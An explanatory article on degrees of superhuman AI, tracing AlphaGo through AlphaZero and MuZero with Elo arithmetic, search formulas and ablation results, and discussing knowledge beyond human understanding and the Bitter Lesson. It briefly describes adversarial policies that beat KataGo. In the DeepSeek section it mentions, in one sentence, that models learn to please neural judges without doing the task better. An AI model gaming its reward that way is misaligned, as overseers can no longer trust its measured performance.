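# Degrees of superhuman AI, and whether its knowledge can exceed human understanding

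## What does it mean for an AI to be superhuman, or for its knowledge to be beyond us?

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than the best human, under stated conditions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division, and the programs that beat world champions at chess and Go are superhuman at those games, regardless of what else they can do. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring the system to be more capable than large organizations of people.

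Much of the closest study of superhuman AI has used board games, especially Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. DeepMind followed it with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. These programs raise two questions that also apply outside games: how far a machine can surpass the best humans, and whether people can come to understand what it has learned.

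### Better than whom, and on what terms

A claim of superhuman ability is incomplete unless it specifies which humans the AI is being compared with. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. A system could beat 99% of the general sample at programming and still lose to most of the professionals. Neither group is likely to include the best human alive at a given task. This is mostly not a problem in games, because tournaments have already identified the best players.

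The conditions of the comparison matter as much. Burnell and colleagues want humans and machines to have the same instructions and tools. They treat speed as a separate measurement, because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours to make the same fix. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, developers state who the human participants were, how they were recruited and how much time they had.

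### Measuring the gap

Go and chess researchers measure differences in strength with Elo ratings, a scale that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player stands *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a lead of 200 points. Then −d/400 is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 comes to about 0.76. The stronger player should collect 76 points from 100 games, perhaps as 76 wins and 24 losses, perhaps as 52 wins and 48 draws. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

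The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee, a score of 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. Five games are weak evidence, because a player exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four of them about 19% of the time, but the results of AlphaGo's successors removed the doubt. Ratings also hold only within the pool of players who produced them, so a Go rating cannot be compared with a chess rating. Even the spacing of the two scales differs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues point out in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that the many draws in top-level chess compress its scale.

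An AI's rating on this scale depends heavily on the conditions it plays under. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compared AlphaGo running on a single machine with AlphaGo running on a large cluster. The cluster version won 77% of their games, a difference of about 210 points. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports a larger gap for AlphaGo Zero. With five seconds per move to look ahead, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185. Without look-ahead, its neural network reached 3,055, which is 684 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. By the formula, it would score about 2% against that version, so whether the same trained network is superhuman depends on a few seconds of computing per move.

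A rating can also hide a weakness to particular opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. They won more than 97% of their games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman, yet they lost to human amateurs. The amateurs beat the trained opponents, which beat KataGo, which beats the amateurs, and a single rating for each player cannot represent this cycle. None of the defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) removed the weakness. "Superhuman" in Go therefore describes results in ordinary play and does not mean that a program can withstand every opponent.

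### How AlphaGo chose a move

The position just before AlphaGo's move 37, in its second game against Lee Sedol, can help explain the techniques behind all these programs. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. Google estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

A *neural network* is a long series of simple calculations. In Go, its input is the board, encoded as a grid of numbers that mark the black stones, white stones and empty points. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the results on, until the last layer produces an answer, such as a probability for every legal move. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training repeatedly compares the network's answer with a target and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. No programmer writes a rule about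 move 37. What the network has learned about Go is stored in its weights, so nobody can understand it just by reading them.

The training target can come from human games or from results. *Reinforcement learning* uses results. A win counts +1 and a loss −1, and training makes the moves of won games more probable and those of lost games less so. A single game is a poor guide because winners make bad moves too, but over many games the good moves turn up more often on the winning side. If a network had only human games to imitate, training would push the probability of move 37 towards 1 in 10,000, however strong the move was. Reinforcement learning does not tie a move's probability to how often humans would play it.

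A system that learns from game results needs an opponent, and in *self-play* the opponent is the system itself or an earlier version of it. The games require only computing time, and the opponent improves as the learner does. AlphaGo's designers first trained a network on human games, then had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only on human games. AlphaGo Zero began from random moves instead. In a position like the one before move 37, its training loop would search ahead, record how often the search favoured each move, play the game to its end and record the winner. It would then adjust the network to bring its immediate move probabilities closer to the search results and its forecast of the winner closer to the actual outcome. The next search would start from this better network and find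 better moves.

In that loop, a *policy network* suggests promising moves and a *value network* estimates who will win (AlphaGo used separate networks, its successors a single one with two outputs). AlphaGo's policy network learned from 30 million positions played on an online Go server, and on positions it had not seen it picked the expert's move 57% of the time. In the position before move 37, such a network gives most of its probability to moves that strong humans like. The value network takes the board as it would stand after a candidate move and returns one number, which approximates the outcome under perfect play, where each player always makes the best possible move. Calculating that outcome exactly is infeasible because a game with about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns has some 10^360 possible sequences. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a winner,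 and a value network trained on whole games memorized the outcomes. Silver and colleagues avoided this by training on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

*Tree search* combines the two networks by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many lines of play from the current board. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits to it. When a simulation reaches the edge of the explored tree, the program evaluates the new position and updates the averages along the path. At the end, it plays the most visited move.

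The bonus explains how the search can come to try a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. For example, if a conventional move has a probability of one half and the same average evaluation as move 37, then after 4,999 visits its bonus is proportional to 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000, the same as for the unvisited move 37. Around then the search begins to try move 37, and if the positions that follow look good, the move's average evaluation, Q, rises and the search visits it more and more.

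### Skill, knowledge and explanation

AlphaGo showed skill by winning the game. Winning does not establish that a system has knowledge, meaning that it represents something true which explains the win, or that it has an explanation it can pass on. For example, a program that searched every continuation in noughts and crosses would never lose, but it would contain nothing about the game except the rules.

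Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, similarly distinguish three sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans do not yet have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. They suggest that one way to show a system has a concept is to transfer it to another agent and see whether that agent gets better at a task. The knowledge need not be put into words, since a set of well-chosen example positions may be enough to transfer it.

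AlphaGo produced move 37 and some numbers but no explanation in words, so people had to supply one. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to an earlier version and then advised the AlphaGo team. He did not know what to make of the move at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. His explanation may be correct, but a good human reason for a move need not match whatever in AlphaGo's weights and search produced it.

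### Three grades of "beyond human understanding"

People call an AI's knowledge "beyond us" in situations that have little in common. In the mildest case, the knowledge is *not yet known*: no human has it, but people could follow it if told. During training, AlphaGo Zero came to choose variations of joseki, the standard corner sequences of Go, that professionals had not known. Anyone can replay them on a board. Schut and colleagues put the chess concepts they extracted from AlphaZero in this category too, because four top grandmasters were able to learn from them.

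A result can also be *checked but not yet understood*, meaning that people have good reason to accept it but no human can explain why it holds. Computers have tabulated perfect play for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from the checkmates one move at a time, so that every entry follows from entries already settled. Some of the wins take over 500 moves, and *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog essay on AlphaZero and perfect play, notes that many of those moves are ones no human player would find. A grandmaster can step through such a win and confirm it but, if asked why the king has to step left at move 40, can often say only that the table gives no other way to win as fast.

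The strongest grade is knowledge *beyond any human*, which no human could understand whatever time, teaching and tools they had. A dog can't learn what a prime number is, however patient its trainer, and every human would be in the same position with knowledge of this grade. This grade is much harder to establish than the other two. It isn't enough that experts are baffled, since Move 37 also baffled professionals and one of them understood it in ten seconds. The evidence has to rule out that people could understand the knowledge with better teachers, better notation and another century of study.

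### Checking, understanding, and who does it

Even in school arithmetic, a person can check that something is true without understanding why. The first *n* odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Algebra confirms it: if the first *n* odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². A reader can verify each step and still wonder what squares have to do with it. If the numbers are drawn as dots, each odd number forms an L-shaped border around the square before it and turns it into the next larger square. Someone who has seen this can also answer a changed question, such as what 5 + 7 + 9 must be (a square of side 5 with a square of side 2 cut out, so 21). Being able to answer the changed question is a fair sign of understanding, and checking the algebra does not by itself give a reader that ability.

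Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. If Lean accepts a proof, people who trust the checker and agree that the formal statement matches what they meant have good reason to believe the theorem, even if nobody has read or understood the argument. Among the AI results of 2026, Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them formalized in Lean, and a Lean-formalized proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups.

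Whether knowledge is beyond us also depends on who counts as "us". The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof spread over several hundred papers by about a hundred authors. Possibly nobody holds all of it in mind. But each part had someone who understood it and could explain it, so the community can be said to understand the proof even if no single member does. The 500-move chess wins are not understood even in this shared way, because there is no specialist who can explain move 200. Understanding can also begin with one person and spread. Fan Hui saw the point of move 37 within seconds, and according to *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's overview of the project, players of all levels have been examining the move ever since.

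## What changed from AlphaGo to AlphaZero to MuZero, and how much stronger did each become?

DeepMind rebuilt AlphaGo several times between 2015 and 2019, each time removing something earlier versions had relied on. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, AlphaZero without settings tuned to a single game, and MuZero without being given the rules to use in its search. The published results only partly support the popular view that every removal also made the program stronger. Strength at Go rose by about 1,450 Elo points between the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and the final AlphaGo Zero, but more than three quarters of that rise came with a version that still learned from human games. AlphaZero and MuZero mainly widened the range of games the same method could learn, adding chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and dozens of video games.

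### AlphaGo in 2015 and 2016

DeepMind calls the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 AlphaGo Fan. It evaluated positions with both a value network and a *rollout*, in which a small, fast policy played both sides from the position at the edge of the search to the end of the game, and AlphaGo recorded the winner. The fast policy picked the human expert's move only 24% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo gave the rollout and the value network equal weight.

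AlphaGo's designers also gave its networks hand-made information about Go. They encoded each position as 48 grids of numbers. A few grids recorded the stones, and most of the others recorded facts useful to a Go player, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a move would succeed in a ladder (a chase that can run across the whole board).

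AlphaGo's self-play training started from a policy network trained on human games and produced one that usually beat it. The search still used the human-trained network, because the whole program played better with it. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans pick out a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

In 2016 all of these parts made AlphaGo stronger. Silver and colleagues ran *ablations*, experiments that remove one component and measure the loss. On a single machine, the complete program was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, to 2,177 without rollouts, and to 1,517 when the policy network chose moves without search. By the Elo formula, the program without rollouts would score less than 2% against the complete one. When the policy network received only 4 of the 48 hand-made grids, AlphaGo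 won 15% of its games against the standard program, compared with 40% when it received 20.

The same experiments show that a better network does not always make AlphaGo stronger, because it can slow the search. A wider policy network beat the standard one in 67% of games when both played without search. Inside AlphaGo it won only 55%, because it took about 50% longer to evaluate a position and so the search examined fewer positions. Averaging the network's answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board made them even more accurate, but slowed AlphaGo so much that it won 5% of its games.

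AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, kept this design but had larger networks and trained its value network on better games. AlphaGo Fan's value network learned from games that the policy network played without looking ahead, whereas AlphaGo Lee's learned from fast games that the full program played against itself. DeepMind repeated this procedure several times, using each improved program's games to train the next value network, an idea that AlphaGo Zero took much further.

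### AlphaGo Zero and the training loop

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned without human games, used no rollouts and had almost no hand-made inputs. Its input was 17 grids showing each player's stones in the last eight positions and the colour to move. It included earlier positions because Go forbids certain repetitions, which a player can't detect from the current board alone.

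The program still had some built-in knowledge of Go. It had the rules and a scoring method, and its network matched the grid shape of the board. Because rotating or reflecting a Go position produces an equivalent one, it also turned every training position into eight.

Two additions matter as much as the removals. One was a *residual* network, which consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input and is easier to train when it is very deep. The other was tree search during training. AlphaGo Fan had used search only to choose moves in play, after its networks had finished learning. A round of AlphaGo Zero's training had four steps, which DeepMind ran in parallel:

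1. The strongest network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulations (about 0.4 seconds) before each move.
2. For every position, the program stores the search's move probabilities and the eventual winner.
3. Training adjusts a copy of the network towards these targets, on positions drawn at random from the last 500,000 games.
4. The adjusted network plays 400 games against the strongest one, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

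The search in step 1 follows the rule from AlphaGo, average evaluation plus bonus. In full, at a position *s* it selects the move *a* with the highest

Q(s, a) + C · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where P is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of visits to it, the sum runs over visits to all moves *b* from the same position, and C is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The square root makes the bonus of a neglected move grow slowly as the search spends its visits elsewhere.

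In a made-up example, the search has run 100 simulations from the current position and is choosing between two moves. The network gave move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. A has 90 visits and an average evaluation of 0.10, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). B has 10 visits and an average of 0.05. If C is 1, A's bonus is 0.8 × 10/91, or about 0.09, and B's is 0.2 × 10/11, or about 0.18. The totals are 0.19 for A and 0.23 for B, so the next simulation tries B, even though B has a lower average and probability.

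The program now works out the board after B and applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, from the opponent's point of view. It continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, then runs the network once on that position. The network returns probabilities for the next moves, which the program stores for later simulations, and a value. If the value is 0.6 for the player who chose B, the program includes this in the averages along the path. B's average becomes (10 × 0.05 + 0.6)/11 = 0.10, level with A's, and its total rises to about 0.27, so the next simulation tries B again. If the value had been −0.5, B's average would have dropped to 0 and its total to 0.17, and the search would have gone back to A.

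Suppose that by the end B has 1,200 visits and A has 400. The search's probabilities, written π, are then 0.75 for B and 0.25 for A, the reverse of what the network first preferred. Step 3 of training feeds this correction back into the network by reducing the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here *z* is the actual result, *v* the network's forecast and *p* its move probabilities. If the network forecast 0.1 and the player won, (z − v)² is 0.81. The sum over moves measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. It is 1.26 in the example and would fall to its minimum, 0.56, if the network gave B 0.75 and A 0.25. In the remaining term, θ is all the network's weights, and *c* is a small constant that discourages large weights, which reduces memorization.

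The loop depends on the search choosing better moves than the network would choose alone. To keep the search from settling on the same few moves, AlphaGo Zero added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the current position. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it also picked moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run used a network of 20 residual blocks and lasted three days. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the match in Seoul. The second run used 40 blocks and lasted 40 days. This larger version beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had previously won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

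### AlphaZero and the version it beat

AlphaZero removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. Chess pawns move only forward, so rotating a position changes the problem, and AlphaZero did not use rotations or reflections in any game. Chess and shogi allow draws, so its network predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning. DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go, but AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for reducing the size of weight adjustments during training. It also dropped the 400-game test of new networks and always generated games with its latest network.

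The training loop was otherwise the same, with 800 simulations per move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the knowledge still built into AlphaZero. The program had the exact rules and used them throughout its search, and its inputs included castling rights and repetition counts. DeepMind also scaled the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game and cut off games that ran too long.

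AlphaZero's training method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

In chess, AlphaZero first played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 28 and drawing 72, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Many chess players complained that AlphaZero had the advantage of a "supercomputer" and that the set-up had crippled Stockfish, as ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* recalls. DeepMind's 2018 paper reported a 1,000-game match, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move and with Stockfish on the kind of hardware it used in championships. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. By the Elo formula, its lead was about 100 points in the first match and about 50 in the second. AlphaZero kept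 an advantage even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion.

Go is the only one of the three games in which AlphaZero can be compared with its predecessor, and Silver and colleagues report that it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's public account (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), describes the opponent as AlphaGo Zero, "the strongest Go player known", but the match used the 20-block version, trained for three days and 700,000 steps. According to a note in the scientific paper, AlphaGo Zero "was ultimately trained for 3.1 million steps over 40 days". Neither the 2017 nor the 2018 paper reports a match between AlphaZero and the 40-day version, so AlphaZero's victory does not show that it was the strongest Go program DeepMind had built.

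Even against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's 61% score is a lead of only about 80 Elo points, and AlphaZero had more training. Both programs trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero used 4,096 positions per step and AlphaGo Zero used 2,048, for totals of about 2.9 billion and 1.4 billion positions (counting repeats). The 40-day version trained on about 6.3 billion with a network twice as deep. From the match, Silver and colleagues drew the modest conclusion that a general method can recover the performance of one that exploited the symmetries of the board.

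### MuZero and planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out the board after a move, list the legal replies, and recognize when the game is over. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules inside the search with three learned functions.

- The *representation* function *h* turns what the program has observed so far, such as the recent board positions, into an array of numbers called a hidden state: s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
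- The *dynamics* function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
- The *prediction* function *f* turns a hidden state into move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ).

In the earlier example, AlphaZero placed a stone at B and evaluated the resulting board. MuZero would compute s₀ from the real board, feed s₀ and move B into *g* to get s₁, feed s₁ and the opponent's reply into *g* to get s₂, and read the probabilities and value from f(s₂). After s₀, it never has a board with the new stones on it. Its training only requires the hidden states to support correct predictions, not to contain enough information to redraw the board.

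To train the functions, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and applies *g* to the five moves that the players actually made next. The loss adds up the errors at the starting position and after each of the five moves:

l = Σ [ error in reward + error in value + error in move probabilities ] + c‖θ‖².

MuZero trains its move probabilities to match the results of the searches it ran when it played those moves. In board games, it trains its value prediction to match the final result, and it leaves out the reward term because there are no rewards before the end. An error in the predictions after the fifth move leads training to adjust all three functions at once, so *h* and *g* learn to keep whatever information *f* needs.

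MuZero still had some contact with the rules. The game environment checked its moves and determined the winner, and MuZero could access the legal moves for the current position but not for hypothetical positions in its search. Its designers also used their knowledge of the rules when choosing its input. In chess, they gave it the last 100 board positions, instead of the eight that AlphaZero received, so that it could predict draws correctly.

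MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go when both programs used 800 simulations per move. In Go, it did so with a smaller network for each step of the search, 16 blocks against 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero's hidden states retain some of the analysis of earlier moves, so each step of the search can build on it, whereas AlphaZero evaluates each position from scratch. Although MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, its learned model still matched AlphaZero's perfect simulator in Go when both programs searched for 10 seconds.

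MuZero's larger advance was learning to play games without a simulator to plan with. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on 57 Atari video games from the screen images. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, MuZero's median score was 2,041%. The best earlier system, R2D2, which learned without planning, had a median of 1,921%. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games and used about half as many frames of play.

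These percentages compare MuZero with a human tester, so they do not show that it could beat the best human Atari players. MuZero beat the tester's score in 51 games and scored lower in six. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of exploration with rare rewards, it scored 0 and the tester scored 4,753. Results for a single game can also depend heavily on chance. The supplement to the 2020 journal version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, gives scores from ten training runs on each of five games. In *Q\*bert*, the mean was about 237,000 and the standard deviation about 193,000.

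MuZero's dynamics function predicts a single next state for each move, so it cannot represent random events such as dice rolls. Schrittwieser and colleagues also did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

### The results side by side

The ratings in the table come from one Go tournament that DeepMind ran in 2017, with five seconds per move. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks. A dash means there is no comparable published figure.

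| Program | Go rating | Main match result | Self-play games | Training | Hardware in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui | about 30 million for the value network | about a month on 50 GPUs | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | – | several months | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 60–0 against top professionals online | – | – | 4 TPUs |
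| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | – | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 4.9 million | 3 days; 64 GPUs adjusted the network | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 29 million | 40 days | 4 TPUs |
| The 40-block network without search | 3,055 | – | as above | as above | – |
| AlphaZero, Go | – | 61% against AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 21 million (2017 run) | 34 hours (2017 run), 13 days (2018 run) | 4 TPUs |
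| AlphaZero, chess | – | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses against Stockfish | 44 million (2017 run) | 9 hours | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero, shogi | – | 91.2% against Elmo | 24 million (2017 run) | 12 hours | 4 TPUs |
| MuZero, board games | – | slightly above AlphaZero in Go, level in chess and shogi | – | 1 million steps; 1,016 TPUs per game | – |

AlphaZero trained quickly but used a great deal of computing. It generated its games on 5,000 TPUs and trained its network on another 64 in the 2017 run and 16 in the 2018 run. MuZero's TPUs were two generations newer, so the two systems' TPU counts are not directly comparable.

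The final version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee and 327 above AlphaGo Master. Even without search, its network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan with search.

Differences this large deserve some caution because programs that play mostly against closely related programs can have inflated ratings. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation to tie the scale to human players, but the ratings above AlphaGo Lee rest on games between programs. The order of the programs is not in doubt, though AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 does not measure how it would score against a person.

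### Did simplification make the programs stronger?

In DeepMind's (2017) Go ratings, AlphaGo Master was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee while still relying on human knowledge, so removing that knowledge doesn't explain the whole climb from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero. Master had the same type of network, training method and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but it kept the hand-made inputs and the rollouts, and its training began with human games. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points higher than Master. If the two programs were otherwise equal, removing the human contribution accounts for at most those 327 points. They may have differed in network size, since DeepMind published the size of AlphaGo Zero's final network but not of Master's.

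A better network explains much of the jump from AlphaGo Lee to Master. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million games from AlphaGo Zero's self-play and combined each with the same search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual one added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, partly because one network runs faster than two. The designers thought the main reason was that a network trained on two tasks learns more widely useful features. The merger simplified the design, but the residual network added layers, with 39 in its main stack against 12 in AlphaGo Lee's networks. Neither gain came from a change in the use of human games, because all four networks learned from the same self-play data.

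Silver and colleagues tested the value of human games separately by training a network with the 20-block design to imitate human players and comparing it with AlphaGo Zero as it learned. The imitator was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After three days, AlphaGo Zero's network was worse at predicting professionals' moves (49% against 54%) but better at predicting who would win their games. This is good evidence that self-play beats imitation. It does not settle whether self-play does worse when it starts from human games, which a fair comparison with AlphaGo Master would have to test.

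The effect of removing a component depends on the rest of the program, as rollouts show most clearly. In 2016, AlphaGo lost more than 700 Elo points without them. A year later, AlphaGo Zero used no rollouts and beat every program that did. Its value estimates came from a much deeper network trained on games played with search, so fast, inaccurate playouts probably had little to add. AlphaGo also played worse without its hand-made inputs, while AlphaGo Zero learned the same facts from the positions of the stones, although it was slow to learn ladders, which human beginners learn early.

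The effect of scale is harder to isolate. For AlphaGo Zero's second run, DeepMind doubled the network's depth, trained it for 13 times as long and adjusted the search settings again, so the program's greater strength can't be attributed to any single change.

All the programs from AlphaGo Zero onwards use search inside the training loop, and Schrittwieser and colleagues tested its contribution. In the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, they kept MuZero's network size and amount of training but replaced its training method with R2D2's, which uses no search. The altered program learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. They also varied the number of simulations per move during training, and networks trained with more search improved faster. Search during training was an addition to the design, and it increased the computation needed to produce training games.

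## When does removing human knowledge make a system better?

Removing human knowledge from an AI system has helped most when the system would otherwise have copied human behaviour or relied on human judgements, and could instead get a reliable score for its own attempts. However, programs that keep facts about the structure of a task often learn faster, and the strongest chess program of 2026 still uses some of them.

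### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for leaving out human knowledge is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. The computing available during a single project is roughly fixed, so a researcher can improve a program mainly by adding knowledge of the task. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computing becomes available, but special-purpose knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make the extra computing harder to use. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

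His examples include chess, where a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's claim is hard to refute because he accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. Whenever a program with built-in knowledge is ahead, a defender can reply that there isn't enough computing power yet. The winning programs also keep some human ideas. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector everywhere in an image. This relies on a human observation that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*,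 a repost of Sutton's essay, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts the historical pattern but asks which problems computing plus general methods keeps winning on, and what tools would work on the rest.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, has since joined Sutton in applying the argument to language models, which learn mostly from human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't produce superhuman ones in many important fields, because human data doesn't contain the theorems and inventions that people have yet to find. They think rewards based on human opinion impose a similar limit. If an expert grades a plan before anyone tries it, the system can't learn that a plan the expert underrated would have worked. They want *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences. For a cake recipe, a grounded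 reward could come from someone who ate the cake and reported how it tasted, rather than from an expert who judged the recipe on paper.

One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, so human work was a tiny share of its training data but still its starting point. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a seed round of reportedly about one billion dollars, according to *Learning from Experience* (2026). His record is unusually good, but he also has a financial stake in the argument.

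### Copying people and learning from results

A network trained to imitate people gives a low probability to moves they rarely play, such as move 37, however strong those moves are. This doesn't strictly limit the network's strength. If players make different mistakes, a network that always picks the most common move avoids many of them, and search can correct more, as it did for AlphaGo.

AlphaGo Zero's network, by contrast, was trained on search results and the outcomes of finished games, and these targets improved as the network did. Such a loop can keep improving the network until the search stops finding improvements.

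Language models can learn from results without any tree search. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization to train its reasoning models. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and a program checks each one. An answer's *advantage* is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where *r* is the answer's own reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because its own better attempts provide the target. If all 16 answers are wrong, however, they all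 equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

The approach therefore depends on several conditions, which board games meet unusually well:

- The score has to be reliable. DeepSeek checked mathematical answers against known solutions and ran code on test cases. It avoided neural networks as judges of reasoning, because a model in long training finds ways to please such a judge without doing the task better. It had no dependable automatic score for writing.
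- Trials have to be cheap. AlphaZero could play millions of games, whereas a trial of a new drug takes years. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and its model improved little there.
- The system needs somewhere to practise, either a simulator or a model of the task that it can learn, as MuZero did. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning did not make the leap from simulations with a single, exact reward to open-ended problems.
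- Exploration has to produce an occasional success. MuZero scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare.

When a system is unlikely to discover good strategies by exploring on its own, designers can first train it on human examples. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a video game of economic planning and warfare. A player takes thousands of actions before learning who won, and random play almost never finds a workable strategy. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games, then penalized it for straying too far from the imitated play during reinforcement learning. The human games got AlphaStar past a stage at which it could have learned little from results alone. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. That is short of superhuman, since it did not show that AlphaStar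 could beat the best player.

### KataGo's shortcuts

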